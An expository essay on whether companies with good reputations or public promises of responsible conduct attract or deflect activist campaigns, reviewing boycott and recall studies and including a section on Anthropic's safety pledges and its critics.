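# Companies That Promise Good Conduct and Their Exposure to Activist Pressure

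## Activist pressure on companies and the question about good reputations

Activists who object to something a company does can ask a government to stop it, or they can press the company directly. The Stanford political economist David Baron, in *Private Politics* (2003), calls the direct route private politics. It is "private" because neither side relies on lawmakers or courts, and "politics" because people try to further their interests by imposing their will on others. Greenpeace took this route in the summer of 2000, when it wanted Coca-Cola to stop using hydrofluorocarbons, gases that warm the climate, in its drinks machines. Baron's *Going Head to Head* (2003) recounts how Greenpeace, which could have lobbied the Australian government or the US Congress for a ban, instead published a poster of Coca-Cola's polar bears on a melting ice cap and urged people to paste copies on the machines.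 Coca-Cola, a sponsor of that year's Sydney Olympics, announced that it would stop using the gases by the Athens Games of 2004.

Some researchers think that a good reputation protects a company from activist campaigns. Others think it attracts them, because critics can hold a company to its public claims of responsibility. King and McDonnell (2015), in *Good Firms, Good Targets*, reached that conclusion from data on boycotts. Another possibility is that activists may simply target large and famous companies, which are also the ones that talk most about their responsibilities.

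A good reputation is at most one of several reasons for activists to target a company. Baron advises activists to look first at companies that sell to ordinary consumers, especially consumers who can easily switch brands, then at companies that pollute or otherwise harm outsiders, and at multinationals, which activists in one country can attack for what they do in another. A maker of machine tools, which sells to other businesses, has less to fear from a boycott. When a company is hard to reach, activists have learned to press its suppliers and distributors instead, as *Self-Regulation and the Market for Activism* describes. Baron covers all of this before suggesting that activists ask whether the company has an image they can exploit. So anyone who finds well-regarded companies under attack has to rule out these other explanations before attributing the attacks to reputation.

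### The tools, and what activists want from them

In a boycott, activists ask customers to stop buying from a company. The best-known success is the 1995 campaign against Shell, which planned to sink the Brent Spar, a disused oil storage structure weighing about 14,500 tons, in the North Sea. German motorists could easily fill up elsewhere, and Baron reports that sales at Shell's German stations fell by 20 to 30 percent, and by as much as 40 percent in some areas. Shell gave up the plan that same month. Most boycotts are far less successful. Kellogg Insight's *How Do Activists Create Change?* (2015) reports that Mary-Hunter McDonnell, Brayden King and Sarah Soule followed 300 large US companies from 1993 to 2009 and counted 210 boycotts, of which about 22 percent ended with the company meeting the demands. The true rate is probably lower, because the three researchers found their boycotts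 through articles and press releases and would have missed any that nobody reported.

Protests such as marches, pickets and occupations depend more on an audience than on customers. Before the German boycott took hold, 14 Greenpeace activists landed on the Brent Spar by boat with nine journalists, who broadcast by satellite. German television showed soaked activists throughout the three-week occupation.

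Activists can pressure a company from the inside by buying its stock and putting a shareholder resolution to a vote at its annual meeting. These resolutions nearly always fail. One asking BP to phase out oil and gas production won only 7 percent of the vote, though Baron notes that it drew considerable public attention. A failed resolution can still get results. In 2011 a shareholder group asked McDonald's to replace its foam cups, and although the resolution failed, it won a respectable share of the vote, and within two years the company was using paper cups in its US stores. People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals, which held stock in more than 80 companies in 2010, wrote its resolutions to get as much press as possible.

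An open letter is the cheapest of these tools. It doesn't reduce the company's sales or force a vote, so its influence depends almost entirely on who signs it. In *The MisAnthropic Statement* of November 2026, for example, Nobel laureates, legal scholars and AI researchers attack the safety claims of the AI developer Anthropic.

Activists use all of these for two purposes. One is to win a concession, which is a change the company makes towards what the campaign demanded. A concession is substantive if the company's conduct changes and symbolic if only its words do, although the distinction can shift over time. Nike spent much of the 1980s and 1990s denying any responsibility for conditions in the factories that made its shoes. In 1999 it wrote a code of conduct for those factories and began auditing them, and in 2001 it set up a responsibility committee and published its first responsibility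 report. Although a report is only words, King argues that producing one changes a company, because it has to hire people who understand the numbers activists care about, sometimes former activists. Among the 300 companies, the share with such a committee rose from about 13 to 28 percent over the period, and the share publishing a report rose from almost nothing to about 26 percent. Fashion could explain part of that rise. The researchers' better evidence for the influence of activists is that the companies they targeted most were the most likely to take these steps.

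The other purpose is publicity for the cause. King thinks activists mainly want people to talk about their issue, whether or not the company gives way. This matters for the question about reputations because the two purposes call for different targets. A campaigner who wants a concession should look for a company that is likely to yield, while one who wants publicity should look for a company that newspapers will write about, and may not mind if it refuses.

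### Reputation, conduct and claims

People who discuss "good companies" tend to conflate reputation, conduct and prosocial claims. Corporate reputation is how favourably outsiders rate a company overall. Conduct is what the company does. A prosocial claim is a public statement by the company that it acts, or will act, for the good of others. The term corporate social responsibility (CSR) adds to the confusion because people use it both for voluntary conduct that benefits society beyond what the law requires and for talk about such conduct.

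Around 2000, BP's claims, reputation and conduct did not match. Its chief executive, John Browne, had told a Stanford audience in 1997 that companies must share responsibility for the planet's future, and BP set a target of cutting its carbon dioxide emissions by 10 percent. Its reputation was good enough that a senior Greenpeace official called it one of the industry's "good guys". Its conduct was mixed. BP built up one of the world's leading solar businesses, but it also remained the largest oil producer on Alaska's North Slope and sought permission to drill in the Arctic National Wildlife Refuge. When activists campaigned against BP over the refuge, a Greenpeace campaigner said that the company's environmental branding had given them the impetus to hold it to its implicit promises.

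In 1982 the civil rights leader Jesse Jackson threatened the brewer Anheuser-Busch with a boycott unless it directed 15 percent of its bank deposits and purchases to black-owned businesses and ensured that 15 percent of its wholesalers were black. The company replied by citing its record, which included $10 million on deposit in minority banks and $18 million in purchases from minority suppliers. Jackson softened his criticism after meeting its chairman in 1983. Outsiders can also misjudge a company's conduct. Greenpeace estimated that the Brent Spar held 5,000 tons of oil sludge, while Shell put the figure at about 100. Greenpeace apologised for its error after Shell had backed down.

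Researchers need numbers for each of the three, and each number has a blind spot.

To measure reputation, many use the World's Most Admired Companies ranking, which the magazine Fortune publishes with the consulting firm Korn Ferry. According to Fortune's *Methodology for World's Most Admired Companies* (2024), the 2024 edition started from about 1,500 candidates, chiefly the 1,000 US companies with the highest revenue, and kept the biggest in each industry, 660 in all. Executives, directors and analysts then rated companies in their own industry. Customers and activists have no vote. Korn Ferry's *Fortune Partnership* lists nine criteria, including investment value, quality of management and social responsibility. The 2026 list had more than 3,000 raters, according to Korn Ferry (2026). Korn Ferry considers financial stability the most important reason for admiration, as Becker's Hospital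 Review reported in *What sets the 'most admired' companies apart*. A high score therefore shows that a company's industry considers it well run and sound, but reveals rather little about whether the public thinks it good. Because the list includes only very large companies, it also can't show what happens to small companies with excellent reputations.

Researchers usually measure a company's conduct by its CSR rating. Rating firms such as KLD, whose data many studies use, score a company's strengths and concerns in areas like the environment, employees and community. These ratings rely on companies' disclosures and written policies, so a company with a large reporting department can outscore one that behaves just as well but documents less. Public controversies also count against a company, and activist campaigns create them. A researcher who finds that poorly rated companies face more campaigns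 may therefore have found, in part, that campaigns lower ratings.

Researchers can measure prosocial claims by counting the press releases in which a company announces its good works. The count shows how much a company talks, but not whether anybody listened or whether the company meant it. Big companies also issue more releases about everything, and a count treats a vague slogan and a dated target alike. Google printed its motto "Don't Be Evil" in the prospectus for its 2004 share sale, but the words were not legally binding, as the Associated Press (2026) points out in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*. A count of press releases would miss the difference between such a motto and a pledge that a company writes into its charter.

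### Three claims in one

People who say that a good name or a loud promise exposes a company to activists could mean any of the following:

1. **Targeting.** Activists choose such companies more often for boycotts, protests, shareholder proposals or open letters.
2. **Harm.** A given campaign costs such companies more, in sales, share price or public esteem.
3. **Concession.** Such companies give way more readily once a campaign has begun.

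The claims about targeting and harm need separate evidence. To test the claim about targeting, a researcher needs data on both companies that were attacked and companies that were not, and has to compare companies of similar size in similar trades. Researchers usually measure harm by looking at share prices around the day a boycott becomes public, but it is unclear whether boycotts lower share prices at all. Baron's survey of this work includes one study of 40 boycotts in which the targets' shares fell and another of 54 targets whose market value rose. This disagreement makes it hard to show that boycotts hurt admired companies more than others.

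A count of concessions leaves out the companies that yield early. Baron compares this problem to the presidential veto. Presidents veto few bills, partly because Congress writes bills with the veto in mind, and many companies similarly change their policies before anyone calls a boycott. A company so anxious about its reputation that it settles after one phone call will never appear in a list of boycotts, so activists will seem to leave it alone even if it concedes the most to them, as it may.

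An invented example shows that each of the three claims can be true without the others. Two supermarket chains, Harrow and Dunmore, are the same size, but Harrow advertises its care for farm animals and Dunmore promises nothing. If activists run six campaigns against Harrow and two against Dunmore over ten years, each campaign costs its target 1 percent of a year's sales, and each chain gives way half the time, only the claim about targeting is true. If each chain instead faces four campaigns and gives way in two, but each campaign costs Harrow 5 percent of sales and Dunmore 1 percent, only the claim about harm is true. If each faces four campaigns at the same cost, but Harrow gives way in three and Dunmore in one, only the claim about concession is true. In the first scenario, Harrow makes three concessions and Dunmore makes one, so someone who counted concessions but not campaigns would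 wrongly conclude that Harrow is readier to concede.

### Anthropic

Among AI developers, the question bears most on Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) says the company has cast itself as "the industry's moral conscience". The prospectus for its share sale, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), gives its legal purpose as the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit, and describes a trust of financially disinterested members with the authority to elect most of the board. Its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which dates from September 2023, ties the training and release of stronger models to safety measures. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the original version committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. Anthropic dropped that commitment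 when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Its announcement (Anthropic, 2026) argued that a single company might find the strictest safeguards impossible to achieve alone. It now publishes safety goals and grades itself on them, but does not treat them as binding. Anthropic has continued to make promises about safety. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) reported in *万亿美元敲钟之夜，有人高喊“我们不想死”* that on 19 November 2026, the day the shares began trading, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, told investors that Anthropic would control the pace of training and release until it was confident that its systems were safe and would stay under human control. Critics can quote such statements back at the company, and the MisAnthropic Statement singles out Anthropic from rivals in the same race because it "uniquely portrays itself as an AI safety company". But by July 2026 Anthropic was also the world's most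 valuable startup, and a company of that size might have drawn many critics without promising anything.

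## The view that public promises make a company a better target

According to the liability view, a company that advertises its good conduct gives activists reasons to target it rather than a rival that behaves the same way but advertises nothing. People expect more of the company, so they notice when it falls short. Critics can quote its statements against it, reporters like stories about an admired company that misbehaves, and managers who have said they care about a problem can hardly deny that it exists. A company could therefore behave better than all its rivals and still face more campaigns, if it had promised even better conduct.

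King and McDonnell tested this view against its opposite. Under what they call a "reputational halo effect", good deeds and a good name would shield a company when something goes wrong or when the public turns against business in general, whereas under a "reputational liability effect" they would make an attack more likely. They found a liability effect for both. According to Sharon Gilad's 2013 review in the online law journal Jotwell, activists were more likely to boycott companies with better reputations and companies that had announced more good works in the preceding six months.

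### The evidence from boycotts

The chapter covers boycotts in the United States between 1990 and 2005. In *Keeping up Appearances*, a companion article on how companies respond to boycotts, McDonnell and King (2013) describe how they assembled data for the same period. Their assistants searched six national newspapers for the word "boycott" and found 195 boycotts of publicly traded companies, with 237 targets. They dropped companies with incomplete records or new owners, which left 221 targets. For each target, they looked at press releases from the six months before the boycott and counted those in which the company associated itself with a good cause, such as disaster relief, education or the arts. They left out news of awards, since a company doesn't control when it receives one. The average target had issued 2.4 of these releases and 54 about other things.

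To measure reputation, the researchers divided the companies in Fortune's ranking into thirds each year. They gave companies in the top third a score of 3, those in the middle third 2, those in the bottom third 1, and unranked companies 0. About 37 percent of the targets were unranked, and the average score across all targets was 1.55, so the ranked targets must have averaged about 2.5. If activists had picked ranked companies at random, that average would have been 2. For it to reach 2.5, targets in the top third must have outnumbered those in the bottom third by at least two and a half to one.

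That ratio is not adjusted for company size, and the better-regarded companies in the data also tended to be larger. McDonnell and King acknowledge that newspaper reporters pay more attention to campaigns against high-profile companies, so the data may also omit boycotts of obscure firms. Gilad thought the result on reputation was unsurprising, because activists were already known to seek out visible companies. The result on announcements was more surprising, and Gilad found it more troubling.

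An earlier working-paper version of *Keeping up Appearances* estimates how a company's announcements, among other factors, change its chance of being boycotted. For each boycotted company, the researchers drew three others at random from the 500 largest listed companies, which gave them 508 for comparison. They then ran a probit regression, a method for modeling yes-or-no outcomes, that included the company's assets, its good-works releases, its other releases, and the number of times activists had boycotted the company and its industry in the past five years. They used the square root of each release count, so going from none to one counts for as much as going from nine to sixteen.

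Companies that issued more press releases about their good works were more likely to face a boycott, even after the model controlled for their other publicity. This is better evidence for the liability view than the result on reputation, because it suggests that activists respond to what a company publicizes, not just how much.

In the same model, larger companies were less likely to face a boycott, which contradicts King's earlier work. The researchers inferred that size attracts boycotts only because large companies do more to promote their good works. But all of their comparison companies came from the 500 largest, while the boycotted companies could be any size, so the boycotted group would tend to be smaller regardless of which companies activists preferred to target. This weakens the claim that promises account for the effect of size, though it doesn't overturn the result on good-works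 releases.

The model also does not control for the Fortune ranking or whether a company sells to the public. Consumer brands are easier to boycott and have more reason to publish positive news about their charity work. Controlling for past boycotts in the industry accounts for only part of this difference.

Causation may also run the other way. McDonnell and King note that a company that expects a boycott may put out more good news before it begins. Boycotts also lead to more announcements, with the average target issuing about one more good-works release in the six months after a boycott than in the six months before. Since activists often return to the same companies, some of the releases that seem to have attracted a boycott may be a response to the previous one.

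Some of the link between good works and boycotts could come from activists who dislike the works. *The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements* (King 2011), which uses US boycotts from the same years, reports religious grievances as the most common kind, at 23 percent. The anti-abortion organisation Life Decisions International, for example, routinely boycotted companies that had given money to reproductive rights groups. It objected to the donations themselves, and the companies had broken no promise by making them.

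### Why a broken promise angers people

King and McDonnell argue that a company with a reputation for responsibility leads people to expect responsible conduct, which makes any lapse more noticeable and more damaging. They add in the working paper that a company's claims about itself are also commitments, because people who support a company that presents itself as generous will expect it to remain so. Staff may hold these expectations more strongly than customers. They cite a survey in which top business students said they would accept lower pay to work for a company with a better social record, and such employees have a personal stake in the record being real.

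Experiments on hypocrisy support this explanation. In *Corporate Hypocrisy* (2009), the marketing researchers Tillmann Wagner, Richard Lutz and Barton Weitz showed people a company's statement about its social responsibility and a report of conduct that contradicted it. People thought the company more hypocritical when the statement came before the conduct than when it came after. In either order, the company could end up worse off for having made the statement. The researchers also found that a company could soften the reaction by changing how abstract its statement was or by "inoculating" its audience (preparing people for bad news before they hear it).

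Jillian Jordan and colleagues looked for the source of the anger in *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?* (2017), a set of five studies about individuals. They found that when someone condemns a bad act, people infer that the speaker doesn't commit it, and that they find the condemnation more convincing than a direct statement of good behaviour. If the speaker turns out to commit the act, people judge the speaker more harshly than someone who simply lied about behaving well. But they didn't think badly of speakers who condemned the act and admitted to committing it. Admitting to an unrelated fault did not soften the judgement. Since the speakers who admitted to the act were just as inconsistent, Jordan and colleagues concluded that people dislike hypocrites for sending a false signal about their own conduct rather than for being inconsistent.

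If this carries over to companies, a chemical maker that says it pollutes too much and is trying to stop should provoke less anger than one that calls itself clean, even if both discharge the same waste. The size of the promise would matter less than whether it misleads people about how the company behaves now.

A company's motives may also count against it. George Newman and Daylian Cain showed in *Tainted Altruism* (2014) that people can judge someone who does good for selfish reasons more harshly than someone who does no good at all. People judged a man who volunteered at a homeless shelter to win the affection of a woman who worked there more harshly than one who took a job in a coffee shop for the same purpose. Companies nearly always gain something from their good works, even if it is only customers, so critics can accuse them of selfishness even when they have kept their word.

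These experiments all measure how an audience reacts to a short description. No participants were asked to choose a company to campaign against. The results make it plausible that the public will be more receptive to a campaign over a broken promise, but activists would still have to foresee this and choose their targets accordingly.

### Using the company's own words

Some activists clearly use a target's public promises against it. *Activists Beyond Borders* (1998), a study of international campaigns by the political scientists Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink, uses the term "accountability politics" for holding powerful actors to policies or principles they have already endorsed. The book is mainly about governments. When the Soviet Union signed the Helsinki Accords in 1975, it accepted human rights language that it probably regarded as harmless, and dissidents in Moscow soon set up a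 group to monitor its compliance.

The same tactic works on companies. In 1990, while Chemical Bank was publicising its part in a low-income housing programme, activists in Yonkers, New York, called for a boycott of the bank, claiming that its policies discriminated against low-income mortgage applicants. The bank had already been saying that banks should help poor families buy homes, so the activists only had to argue about the facts. Greenpeace had a harder job with the Brent Spar, because it first had to convince the public that sinking an oil installation at sea was wrong.

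A promise doesn't have to be that specific to be useful to activists. When the Earth Island Institute, an environmental group, organised a boycott of Heinz's StarKist tuna over the dolphins that died in fishing nets, its director did not expect to reduce the company's revenue noticeably. McDonnell and King recount that Heinz was an attractive target because a reputation for slaughtering dolphins was so far from the health-conscious and caring image it wanted. The activists didn't need to quote a promise about dolphins, because the contrast with Heinz's general image was enough.

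Still, activists can use a company's words against it only if those words relate to what it is doing wrong. A bank's support for the opera doesn't help anyone who wants to attack its mortgage policy. The boycott studies count relevant and irrelevant announcements alike, so they don't show whether activists were using companies' words or just going after the sort of company that issues them. A better test would record whether boycotters cited a statement by the company, and whether companies with relevant promises faced more boycotts than similar companies with irrelevant ones.

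### Press coverage and the industry leader

King and McDonnell's other explanation is that targeting a well-regarded company attracts more publicity. King's analysis of boycott coverage supports this. Companies with higher reputation rankings received more national press attention once a boycott began, although a higher ranking also reduced the initial fall in their share price. Larger companies also received more coverage, so reputation seems to have an effect in addition to that of size.

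Press coverage matters a great deal to activists because boycotts rarely do much direct damage. In the Northwestern Institute for Policy Research's *Do Boycotts Work?*, King says that the typical boycott has little impact on sales revenue, and King's research links press attention to a greater chance of concessions. Winning over an admired company may also lead several of its rivals to change without further campaigning. The working paper cites research suggesting that activists target reputable companies because these lead their industries and other companies tend to copy them.

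This argument is good for reputation but weaker for promises. A company can top the Fortune ranking because its peers admire its profits, and reporters will cover a boycott of it whether or not it has promised anything. The publicity argument fully supports the liability view only if the contradiction between promise and conduct attracts more coverage than the company's fame would have attracted anyway. The StarKist campaign suggests that activists believe it does. King's data on coverage can't settle this because they measure the company's rank, not its promises.

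### Whether a company that cares is easier to move

Activists may also prefer a company that claims to care because they expect it to give in. In Georgetown University's *Boycotts Convince Highly Reputable Companies to Increase Giving*, Mary-Hunter McDonnell explained the companion article's results by saying that companies with good reputations worry a lot about losing them and "respond defensively" to threats. A company with more to lose should be willing to concede more to end a campaign.

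Economic theory also supports this view. Baron and Daniel Diermeier, in *Strategic Activism and Nonmarket Strategy* (2007), treat a campaign as a demand backed by a threat of harm. In their model, activists prefer companies that are likely to yield, so a company can make itself a less attractive target by building a reputation for fighting. In a 2009 paper on moral management, Baron considers companies whose managers have moral motives. Those companies are easier targets than purely self-interested ones, so their good intentions can bring them more pressure.

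This is harder to apply to promises, because any company can say that it cares. If saying so attracted only praise, hard-nosed companies would say it too, and activists would learn nothing from it. A promise is a useful sign that a company is likely to yield only if making it does more harm to a company that doesn't mean it, for instance because critics will catch it out. A company's response to past campaigns is better evidence, but researchers disagree about whether a record of openness attracts activists or puts them off. McDonnell, Soule and King (2017) argue in *Taking Aim* that activists most often target the companies that have been most receptive and those that have been most resistant, and mostly leave the neutral ones alone. They tested this on 300 large companies over fifteen years.

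A company can also respond defensively without conceding what activists want. Georgetown reports that boycotts led highly reputable companies to increase their corporate philanthropy by up to 30 percent. None of the press releases that McDonnell and King collected after a boycott mentioned the boycott. An activist who wanted Heinz to protect dolphins would gain little if the company gave more money to schools. The soft-target argument depends on whether well-regarded companies make more concessions, which is an empirical question.

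### An activist's choice between two companies

An invented example shows how these considerations combine. An activist group can afford one campaign and estimates what it would gain from each possible target:

payoff = chance of concession × value of the change + publicity − cost

Company A promises good conduct and Company B promises nothing, but both do the same harm, and the group values an end to it at 10 in either case. It thinks A has a 0.4 chance of giving way and B a 0.2 chance. A campaign against A would bring publicity worth 5, and one against B publicity worth 2. Either campaign costs 3. The payoff from A is 0.4 × 10 + 5 − 3 = 6, and the payoff from B is 0.2 × 10 + 2 − 3 = 1, so the group goes after A. Other assumptions give different results:

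| Assumption | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---:|---:|
| As above | 6 | 1 |
| A brings no more publicity than B | 3 | 1 |
| A is no more likely to give way than B | 4 | 1 |
| A has neither advantage | 1 | 1 |
| Changing B is worth 40 | 6 | 7 |
| Changing A is worth 2, changing B is worth 20 | 2.8 | 3 |
| Changing either is worth 40 | 18 | 7 |

A's promise can make it the better target through either publicity or softness alone. If the promise affects neither, the group has no reason to prefer A, and the liability view fails. It also fails if B behaves badly enough. At the original odds, B becomes the better target only if a change there is worth more than 35, three and a half times the value of the change at A. A promise can therefore outweigh a moderate difference in conduct but not an extreme one. This fits the argument in *Taking Aim*, since a very resistant company may still be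 worth attacking if there is enough to gain.

If A keeps most of its promise, only a small fault remains for activists to correct. In the table, a change worth 2 at A and one worth 20 at B leave the group nearly indifferent between the two companies. A company can reach this position by improving before anyone attacks it. The management scholars Amer and Bonardi point out that research on activism has tended to neglect this possibility. The liability view's prediction is therefore clearest for companies that behave alike but promise different things. A study that compares companies without measuring their conduct will mix the rows of the table together, and could find either a liability or a halo depending on which kind of company is more common in its sample.

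The group's budget matters as well. In the first row, a campaign against B still has a positive payoff, so a group that could afford two campaigns would run both. A's promise would then not have drawn an extra campaign, though it might have made the campaign against A start sooner. A group that cares only about publicity would campaign against A even with no chance of winning, because its payoff would be 5 − 3 = 2, but it would leave B alone because that campaign would have a negative payoff.

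The best target for the activist may not be the best one for everyone else. King worries in *Can Citizen Campaigns and Voluntary Standards Make Businesses Socially Responsible?* (2013) that activists depend so heavily on the press that they pursue prestigious companies like Nike and Apple while worse offenders escape attention. Gilad similarly concluded from the boycott results that responsible companies come under pressure and improve further, while irresponsible ones have little reason to change. But a company can make prominent promises and also do serious harm, as in the last row of the table, where A is by far the best target. In *Private Politics and Public Interest* (2014), Abito, Besanko and Diermeier find that a campaign typically benefits society in much the same case, when the company cares intensely about its reputation, the harm at stake is large, and the activist is not too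 passionate.

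## The view that a good reputation protects a company

According to the insurance view, a company that has done good in the past is punished less when something goes wrong, because people who think well of it are slower to blame it. *The Relationship between Corporate Philanthropy and Shareholder Wealth* (Godfrey, 2005) gives the fullest version of the argument, summarized as "good deeds earn chits". Godfrey, a management scholar at Brigham Young University, wanted to explain why managers who care only about profit might still give money away. After Google set aside $265 million from its share sale for charity, BYU News used the argument in *Corporate philanthropy adds to shareholder wealth, says BYU study* to answer people who think such money belongs to shareholders.

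### How goodwill could work as insurance

A company can insure a factory against fire, but it can't insure its reputation. Insurers need many similar things to cover, and the losses must be accidental and measurable. The trust that staff and suppliers place in a company meets none of these requirements. It differs from one company to the next, managers often destroy it on purpose (by closing a plant, for example), and nobody knows exactly what it was worth. Godfrey argues in four steps that philanthropy can provide this protection instead.

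First, the company does something a community approves of. Communities disagree, so the same donation can earn goodwill from one and resentment from another. In 1990, anti-abortion groups pressed AT&T to end its long-standing donations to Planned Parenthood. AT&T stopped giving and lost the goodwill of abortion-rights supporters, but it didn't win over the anti-abortion groups, who had seen it stop only under pressure.

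Second, the community has to believe that the company was sincere. Godfrey cites psychological research in which people liked someone less once they took a kindness as an attempt to win favour, a result much like Newman and Cain's. Failing either condition is enough to lose goodwill, so a company loses it by doing a good deed with a suspect motive or by giving sincerely to a cause the community hates.

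Third, the company does some harm, and people have to decide how much to blame it. Godfrey borrows from criminal law, where a harmful act usually counts as an offence only if the person who did it had a guilty mind (*mens rea*), meaning they intended the harm, knew of it, or were negligent or reckless. If people judge companies the same way, past good deeds work like character evidence at a trial. When the toymaker Mattel discovered lead paint on its toys in 2007, the public could see either an honest mistake or a failure to supervise its Chinese suppliers. Minor and Morgan (2011), in *CSR as Reputation Insurance*, argue that Mattel's reputation as a responsible company would help people decide between the two.

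Finally, when people judge the company less harshly, customers and staff lose less trust in it, and those who might have punished it do so more lightly or not at all. Godfrey counts boycotts and negative publicity campaigns among the possible punishments, so the theory applies directly to activists.

Most of this depends on the second step, and sincerity is hard to demonstrate. Minor and Morgan point out that good works earn little protection if nobody hears about them, so a company has to publicise them. But publicity also makes them look more like an attempt to win favour, and King and McDonnell linked announcements of good works to boycotts.

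Godfrey also expects good deeds to help a company most when the other evidence about its character is unclear, and least when that evidence is plainly bad. Charity could not have saved Enron, for example. The oil company Unocal is a harder case. Activists accused it and its partners of repression and environmental damage around a gas pipeline in Burma. Unocal denied the charges and pointed to its spending on schools and health care in the same region, in effect arguing that a company that spent money this way would be unlikely to do what the activists alleged.

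Godfrey also calculates the most a company should spend on goodwill. Suppose a company has safe assets worth *A* and other assets worth *L*, such as customer loyalty, which it will lose with probability *α*. Its expected wealth is *A* + (1 − *α*)*L*. If it spends *p* on good works that fully protect *L*, its wealth is *A* + *L* − *p*. The two are equal when *p* = *αL*, so a company with a 5 percent chance of losing $2 billion in customer loyalty should spend at most $100 million. The calculation takes *α* as given, so it leaves out the possibility that announcing good works makes a campaign more likely and raises the risk the company is paying to insure against.

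### Share prices after lawsuits and recalls

Godfrey, Merrill and Hansen (2009), in *The Relationship Between Corporate Social Responsibility and Shareholder Value*, tested the theory with an event study of 178 legal and regulatory actions against companies between 1993 and 2003. An event study compares a company's share return around the day of some news with the return investors would otherwise have expected. They distinguished "institutional" CSR, which is for society at large or groups that don't trade with the company, from "technical" CSR, which is for its trading partners. Only institutional CSR reduced the fall in the share price.

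This fits Godfrey's emphasis on sincerity. A company that treats its customers well will probably sell more, so treating them well is weak evidence of its character. A donation to a distant school is less obviously self-interested. Another possible explanation for the result is that many of the legal actions were about how companies had treated their trading partners. Technical CSR would then have been in the same area as the alleged wrong, and the accusation would have directly undermined it.

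Minor and Morgan studied 184 product recalls by S&P 500 companies between 1991 and 2006, which they took from the index of the Wall Street Journal. They used KLD's ratings to sort the companies by whether they did good, did harm, both or neither. They measured the abnormal change in share price over the day of the announcement and the day before, in case the news had leaked.

| Company's record before the recall | Recalls | Average abnormal change | Standard deviation |
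|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Good only | 19 | +1.10% | 2.97% |
| Neither | 55 | −0.50% | 4.63% |
| Harm only | 83 | −0.90% | 5.86% |
| Good and harm | 27 | −2.51% | 8.97% |

The gap between the top and bottom rows is roughly $720 million for a company worth $20 billion, which was about the average. Minor and Morgan conclude that a company that does both good and harm would be better off doing neither, because investors see its good works as an attempt to hide the harm.

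The data are too noisy to support this with much confidence. Companies that did both good and harm lost 1.6 percentage points more than companies that only did harm, but one group has only 27 recalls and the results vary widely. The standard error of the difference is therefore about 1.8 points, so the gap could easily be chance. The gap between companies that only did good and those that did neither is also 1.6 points, with a standard error of about 0.9. That is more suggestive but still not significant by the usual threshold.

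The share price is also an imperfect measure of reputation because, as Minor and Morgan acknowledge, it reflects the direct cost of the recall as well as any damage to the company's name. A careful company may have both better ratings and cheaper recalls, so its shares could hold up better even if investors gave it no credit for good conduct.

Minor and Morgan also compare two makers of stents, the small tubes that hold arteries open. Boston Scientific and Guidant had similar ratings for doing good, but Boston Scientific usually had the worse rating for harm. When Boston Scientific recalled a stent in 1998, its shares rose 5.54 percent more than expected, perhaps because investors took the recall as a sign of vigilance. A second recall in 1999 cost it 5.66 percent, and one in 2004 cost it 18.9 percent. In 2006 both companies announced recalls, and Boston Scientific lost 12.06 percent while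 Guidant lost 4.9 percent. Guidant doesn't always fit the pattern, since it lost 6.5 percent after a recall in 2001, when its ratings resembled those of Boston Scientific in 1998.

Boston Scientific's decline after its first recall may be typical. HEC Paris, citing a 2017 study by Shiu and Yang, reports that the protection from CSR quickly disappears after a second bad event. Character evidence would work the same way, since a jury that forgives one accident will be less willing to forgive another.

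Customers also seem to make allowances for companies they think are responsible. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Does Social Responsibility Help Protect a Company's Reputation?* describes a survey of 854 customers of a commercial bank. The bank's reputation for social responsibility influenced their willingness to overlook bad news more than its reputation for good service or attentiveness to customers did. However, these customers were only predicting their reactions, which is easier than staying loyal during a real scandal. *The buffering effects of CSR reputation in times of product-harm crisis* reports a randomised experiment in which a food or retail company had either a good or a bad CSR reputation, and its product became dangerous through either tampering or a preventable failure. The company with the good reputation kept that reputation intact after the tampering and lost only a little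 of it after the preventable failure.

*Corporate Social Performance and Firm Risk* (Orlitzky and Benjamin, 2001), a meta-analysis of earlier studies, found that companies with better social performance tended to have lower financial risk. But the causation seemed to run both ways, with less risky companies going on to improve their social performance. Stable companies may have more money for good works, and the same stability could help them through a lawsuit or a recall.

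### When a good name makes the damage worse

Car recalls are evidence against this view. Rhee and Haunschild (2006), in *The Liability of Good Reputation*, studied recalls in the United States from 1975 to 1999 and found that carmakers with better reputations suffered a larger market penalty. Buyers expect fewer defects from such a company, so a defect disappoints them more. The penalty was smaller for carmakers with few equally reputable competitors, presumably because disappointed buyers had few comparable alternatives. It was also smaller for specialists with a focused product identity. Cavazos, Rutherford and Shahzad (2023), in *Attribute-based product reputation as a market signal*, analysed 17,879 recalls by 15 carmakers between 1967 and 2016. They also start from the idea that a reputation for good products sets expectations, both inside and outside the company.

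The marketing researchers Michelle Roehm and Michael Brady found something similar for famous brands, according to *A company's good reputation can be a bad thing* (2007). When a product doesn't work or the service is poor, people's opinion of an admired brand can fall below their opinion of an ordinary one. But admired brands fared better when the failure was severe. Disappointed expectations alone can't explain this, because a severe failure should disappoint people more.

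In the mid-2000s it emerged that many US companies had backdated executive stock options, pretending to have granted them on an earlier day when the share price was lower, which made them worth more. Jay Janney and Steve Gove (2011) examined how investors reacted when companies disclosed their involvement. A good overall reputation for CSR reduced the fall in share price, but a good reputation for corporate governance made it worse. Backdating is a failure of governance, so it made companies known for good governance look hypocritical.

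The working paper *CEO hypocrisy* applies the same idea to executive pay at large listed US companies between 1992 and 2007. It estimates how much each chief executive should have earned, given the demands of the job, and uses negative press coverage to measure public anger at any excess. Overpaid chief executives got more bad press if their companies were known for philanthropy, and less if their companies had good records on the environment, diversity or the treatment of employees. In the cases that looked hypocritical, bad press also led to a significant cut in the excess pay.

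The authors interpret this as a difference between lapses in the same moral domain as the good deeds and lapses in another one. They reason that an executive who gives away the company's money but doesn't accept lower pay looks selfish, because the giving costs the executive very little and a pay cut would cost a lot. But excessive pay isn't obviously closer to philanthropy than to the treatment of employees, who may well resent it, yet a good record with employees helped. Someone who sorted the domains differently before seeing the data might have predicted the opposite result.

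The effect of a good reputation also depends on who is judging. Anastasiya Zavyalova and colleagues (2016) studied donations to US universities after breaches of college sports rules, comparing alumni, who tend to identify with their university, with other donors. A high reputation was more of an asset with alumni and more of a burden with other donors. Most activists have no such attachment to the companies they target, so a company's goodwill may be weakest among the people most likely to organise a campaign against it.

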